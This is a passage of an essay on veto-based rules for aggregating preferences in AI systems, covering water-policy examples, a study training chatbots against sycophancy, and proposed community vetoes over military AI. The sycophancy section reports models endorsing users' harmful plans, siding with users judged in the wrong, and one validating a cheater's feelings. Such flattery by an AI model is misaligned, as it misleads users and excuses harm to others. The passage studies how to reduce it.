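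The proof that some policy always survives comes from a 2024 paper by Chaudhury and colleagues on federated learning, in which many data owners train one model without pooling their data. In that paper, the shape contains possible models instead of policies. The 2026 paper *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* also applies the core to a practically unlimited set of options.

Suppose the water authority has a single gate, and a policy is the share of days on which it is open. The possible policies then form a line from 0% to 100%. The village wants the gate open as little as possible, and the farms and the town want it open as much as possible. If each party has equal weight, the village can veto the top third of the line and the other two can veto the bottom two-thirds, so the gate opens on 67% of days. If each person has equal weight, the villagers can veto only the top 2%, and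 the gate opens on 98% of days. This 2% veto is still slightly more than they had with a short list of plans, where rounding left them with none.

The result depends on how the designers describe the system's behaviour. Suppose they record opening the gate by hand and opening it by motor as separate actions, although the water flows the same way. The line of policies becomes a triangle, and more of its area represents policies that keep the gate open most of the time. With the parties counted equally, the village's third covers only policies that open the gate on more than 82% of days, so the gate opens on 82% of days instead of 67%. Splitting plan C into variants weakened the village in the same way, but here the villagers have no list on which they could spot the duplicates.

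As with a list of plans, a veto over a third of the options is too little if most of them are dangerous. This would be the case if, for example, opening the gate on more than one day in ten put the village's supply at risk.

### What the experiments compared

The experiments in *Policy Aggregation* left out the veto core and compared six other rules in a simulation of five warehouses. An inspector can visit only one warehouse at a time, and neglected warehouses become more likely to have an incident. The simulated people cared about different warehouses and scored incidents on different scales. The table gives the Gini index of their results, where 0 means everyone did equally well.

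| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Most approvals, 80% threshold | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Most approvals, 90% threshold | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest shared quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Maximizing total reward almost ignored one person. Leximin also did badly, because the scores were not on a common scale. But the test favours rules that ignore scale, because the index rescales each person's results to run from their worst possible outcome to their best before comparing people.

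The rule in the last row chooses a policy that each person ranks above as large a share of all policies as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this share can always be at least 37%, however many people there are. With *n* people, the veto core guarantees each person only that the chosen policy is not among roughly the worst 1/*n* in their own ranking, which is a much weaker guarantee when *n* is large.

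In the gate example, the quantile rule would open the gate on half of all days, because each party then ranks the result above half of the policies. The answer is the same whether the village has 200 people or one. The rule therefore protects a small minority much better than rationed vetoes do, but it would also give one eccentric who hated open gates as much influence as 10,000 people who needed the water.

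### Training a model on answers that nobody vetoes

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually tell it only their own side, and chatbots tend to agree with them. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this by giving the other people involved a veto. To avoid a tyranny of the majority, the method uses vetoes instead of adding up preferences. A copy of the model being trained supplies all the judgments, and it stays unchanged while the training data are being made.

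1. The copy lists people whom the user's situation affects and keeps the three most relevant. If a researcher asks whether to have AI write their conference reviews, these are the authors of the papers, the chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner.
2. The model writes ten answers. It writes some in the usual way, some from the point of view of the people affected, and some after retelling the story as another person would.
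3. The copy labels each answer as supporting or criticizing the user. It then simulates the three people and the user, each of whom accepts or vetoes the answer according to whether they could live with that stance.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer answers that all four accept to answers that at least one vetoes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained four models in this way and report the following overall results.

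| What the test measured | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Siding with users whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Excusing both people when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsement on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

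The first row counts only answers that clearly endorse or criticize the user. In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, such answers rose from 16% to 86% of the total. The share of them that endorsed the user fell from 52% to 3%, but endorsements per thousand questions fell less steeply, from about 80 to 24. Much of the improvement came from criticizing harmful plans on which the model had previously taken no clear position. That is still worthwhile, since a user may take the lack of a clear position for approval.

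The simulated vetoes seem to matter. When the same model picked the answers it preferred without simulating anyone, training raised its endorsement of harmful plans to 59%. Telling the untrained model to consider the people affected cut its rate to 13%, a large drop for one sentence of instruction but still well above the 3% reached with simulated vetoes.

The training made Qwen3-8B too critical on one test. It blamed more of the users whom readers had judged to be in the right, although its verdicts were still better overall than those of any other method tested. When both people in a conflict told their story, it was about as likely to blame both as to excuse both.

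On general questions, the model endorsed users 83% of the time after the first round of training and 45% after the third, while people endorsed them about half the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that more rounds would lower the rate further, because an answer that offends no simulated stakeholder is only a rough stand-in for good advice.

The model also answered as though it were one of the injured parties, describing its own hurt feelings, in 27% of its responses to statements of harmful intent. An extra round of training reduced this to 5%.

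### When someone objects to almost every answer

Requiring all four simulated people to agree ruled out most answers. In a sample from the first round of training on general questions, at least one person vetoed 84% of the critical answers and 85% of the supportive ones. By the third round, these rates had fallen to 68% and 75%. The similar rates suggest that the simulated people were not just rejecting any answer that supported the user.

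Even moderate veto rates can leave a question with no acceptable answer. If four people each independently veto 37% of answers, about 84% of answers get at least one veto. With ten candidate answers, each with a 16% chance of surviving, about 17% of questions would have no acceptable answer. The real share could be higher because the vetoes depend on whether an answer supports or criticizes the user, so answers that take the same side tend to be vetoed together.

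With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people at first vetoed every answer, which left nothing to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues solved this by having an AI coding agent adjust the prompts and settings for each new model. This is reasonable engineering, but it lets the designers control how readily the simulated people object. A real minority would not feel secure with a veto that someone else could adjust whenever it blocked too much.

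A total deadlock does little damage during training because the question drops out of the training data and the model keeps its existing behavior. The default is therefore the flattering chatbot that the method was meant to improve. A chatbot talking to a user has to give some reply, so a rule that let people veto its actual replies would need another default.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to refuse to take sides. They found that, when users described harmful plans, this model was much more likely than the veto-trained model to accept their framing and validate their feelings. It told one user who had cheated on his girlfriend that his feelings were valid, and did not address the cheating.

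### Vetoing on someone else's behalf

The method depends on the model accurately predicting what other people would object to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not ask real partners or conference chairs which answers they would veto, and they warn that the simulations may reproduce stereotypes. The choice of simulator also affects the result. When they used larger models to simulate the stakeholders, GPT 5.5 did about as well as the small model, while DeepSeek-V4 was consistently the worst.

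People make similar mistakes about one another. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked more than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept faster decisions on welfare benefits if AI made more errors. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness even when paid for accurate guesses.

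The error was in the more dangerous direction, because someone vetoing on claimants' behalf would have allowed systems that many claimants would have refused. A simulated person could help by raising objections that the designers had missed, since a false alarm usually requires only a second look. But a simulation that raises no objection is poor evidence that the real person consents.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that stakeholders could instead set minimum requirements before anyone deploys a system, such as a limit on bias in software that screens job applications. It suggests combining different people's numerical limits with rules based on the median, which resist extreme or strategic answers.

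Such a rule would not protect a small group with good reason to be strict. If the 200 villagers wanted a limit of 1% on the risk to their water and the other 10,000 people accepted 5%, the median would be 5%. Bachmann and colleagues recognize the underlying problem and question whether a system should treat all stakeholders alike, because equal treatment would rule out giving more weight to those the system affects most.

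### A say over preferences about oneself

Thomas Cederborg's argument concerns a much more powerful system that would act for all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. People would still disagree, so one version of the proposal gives each person a delegate in a simulated parliament. The delegates bargain as though a lottery would settle the final vote, with each proposal's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

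Cederborg points out that this procedure rewards people who want to hurt others, and that the reward grows with the harm they want to do. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics who want to punish everyone else, and the punishment would do 1,000 units of harm to each victim. The lottery gives the fanatics a 1% chance of winning, so the expected harm to each victim is 10 units. To avoid the lottery, the victims' delegates would accept a guaranteed punishment of up to 10 units. If the fanatics sincerely wanted something a hundred times worse, the delegates would accept up to 1,000. Yudkowsky has agreed that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from a lottery.

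Majority voting would remove the fanatics' advantage but let any majority do what it liked to everyone else. Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off would leave no options, because in a large population every action, including doing nothing, is worse for someone. Excluding fanatics would help with that group, but Cederborg replies that the lottery would still favour whoever among the rest was most determined to hurt others.

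He traces these problems to how the system adopts preferences about what should happen to a person. It takes them from billions of other people, and the person has no real influence over which ones it adopts. He considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for a safe system. In one version of his remedy, the system ignores other people's preferences about a person unless those preferences reflect concern for the person's well-being or the person agrees to let them count.

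Cederborg illustrates the conflict with a man called Dave who likes to crack his knuckles. Everybody else wants the system to change Dave so that he no longer enjoys it, and this is the only disagreement. A system that does what the group wants would change him, while one that gives him a say over preferences about himself would leave him alone.

This is a category veto over reasons instead of outcomes, and it resembles the proposal to answer Sen's paradox by ignoring meddlesome preferences. Its scope depends on what makes a preference "about" someone. The rule protects people from those who want to hurt them, but not from harm caused in pursuit of something else. In the water example, the farms want more water and have no wishes about the villagers, so their preference would count in full and the system could still choose plan C.

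The rule could also protect the wrong party. Suppose a factory owner upstream pollutes the river and the villagers want the system to make her stop. Read literally, the rule would require the system to ignore their preference, because it is about the owner, does not express concern for her well-being, and she doesn't agree to let it count. The villagers could restate it as a preference for clean water, but then the fanatics could try restating theirs as a preference for a world without heretics.

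The exception for well-being is also open to abuse, because some fanatics sincerely believe that punishment saves the victim's soul. Cederborg accepts that some cases will be unclear and presents his rule as one of many possible versions. But the designers would have to define "about" and "well-being" before anyone could use the protection, and a powerful system would apply their definitions to everybody.

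### A veto for communities exposed to military uses of AI

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a veto for human committees rather than a rule inside a machine. They argue that researchers and universities already document the dangers of military AI but have no authority to act on them. They would therefore let universities, funders and other research bodies block the transfer or deployment of research. They would also give this veto directly to the communities most exposed to military AI, such as people living where armies use automated targeting and minorities under mass surveillance.

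To keep the category narrow, the proposal would let the committee act only on credible, documented risks of specified kinds, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and breaches of international humanitarian law. Research and publication would remain free. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would review every veto once a year.

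One of its precedents is the institutional review board, which must approve American research on human subjects before it begins. These boards show that a research institution can operate under a binding veto. But as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, the boards consider only risks to a study's participants and have no say over how others later use the results.

The sample rules do not give communities the veto that the argument supports. In the model charter for a university committee, three of the eight members are researchers, two are experts in ethics or policy, one is a legal expert, and two represent communities. A veto needs five votes, so the two community representatives need three of the other six members to join them, and five of those six could impose a veto against the representatives' wishes. The committee holds the veto, and the communities' quarter of the votes is closer to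 Young's guaranteed voice than to a power to block.

The charter could give them a real veto by requiring the consent of both representatives before any transfer that falls within the listed risks. The university would then have to decide which communities to include and how they choose their representatives. A general-purpose surveillance tool could affect people in dozens of countries, and two seats could not represent them all.

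The category is also broader in the examples. A sample condition for research grants would require a committee to review all funded work on autonomous systems before publication, although the proposal includes a promise not to interfere with publication. Sahoo and colleagues likewise list a veto review before publication among the points where institutions could have intervened in the case of facial recognition.

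This is partly a drafting problem, but it also reflects how AI research spreads. Anyone can copy a published model, modify it and pass it on, which is not true of a nuclear plant. Publishing a model is therefore a form of transfer, and a veto that begins only after publication may come too late. The rules could exempt papers and cover only the release of working models and code, which would be narrower than the sample grant condition but wider than a veto over sales to armies.

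Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a mathematical model that assumes a veto is fully effective, so it cannot show whether a veto would work. In the model, with six organizations in a chain, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 13% without a veto and, because of that assumption, 100% with one. They call for studies of real veto decisions, which could test the assumption.
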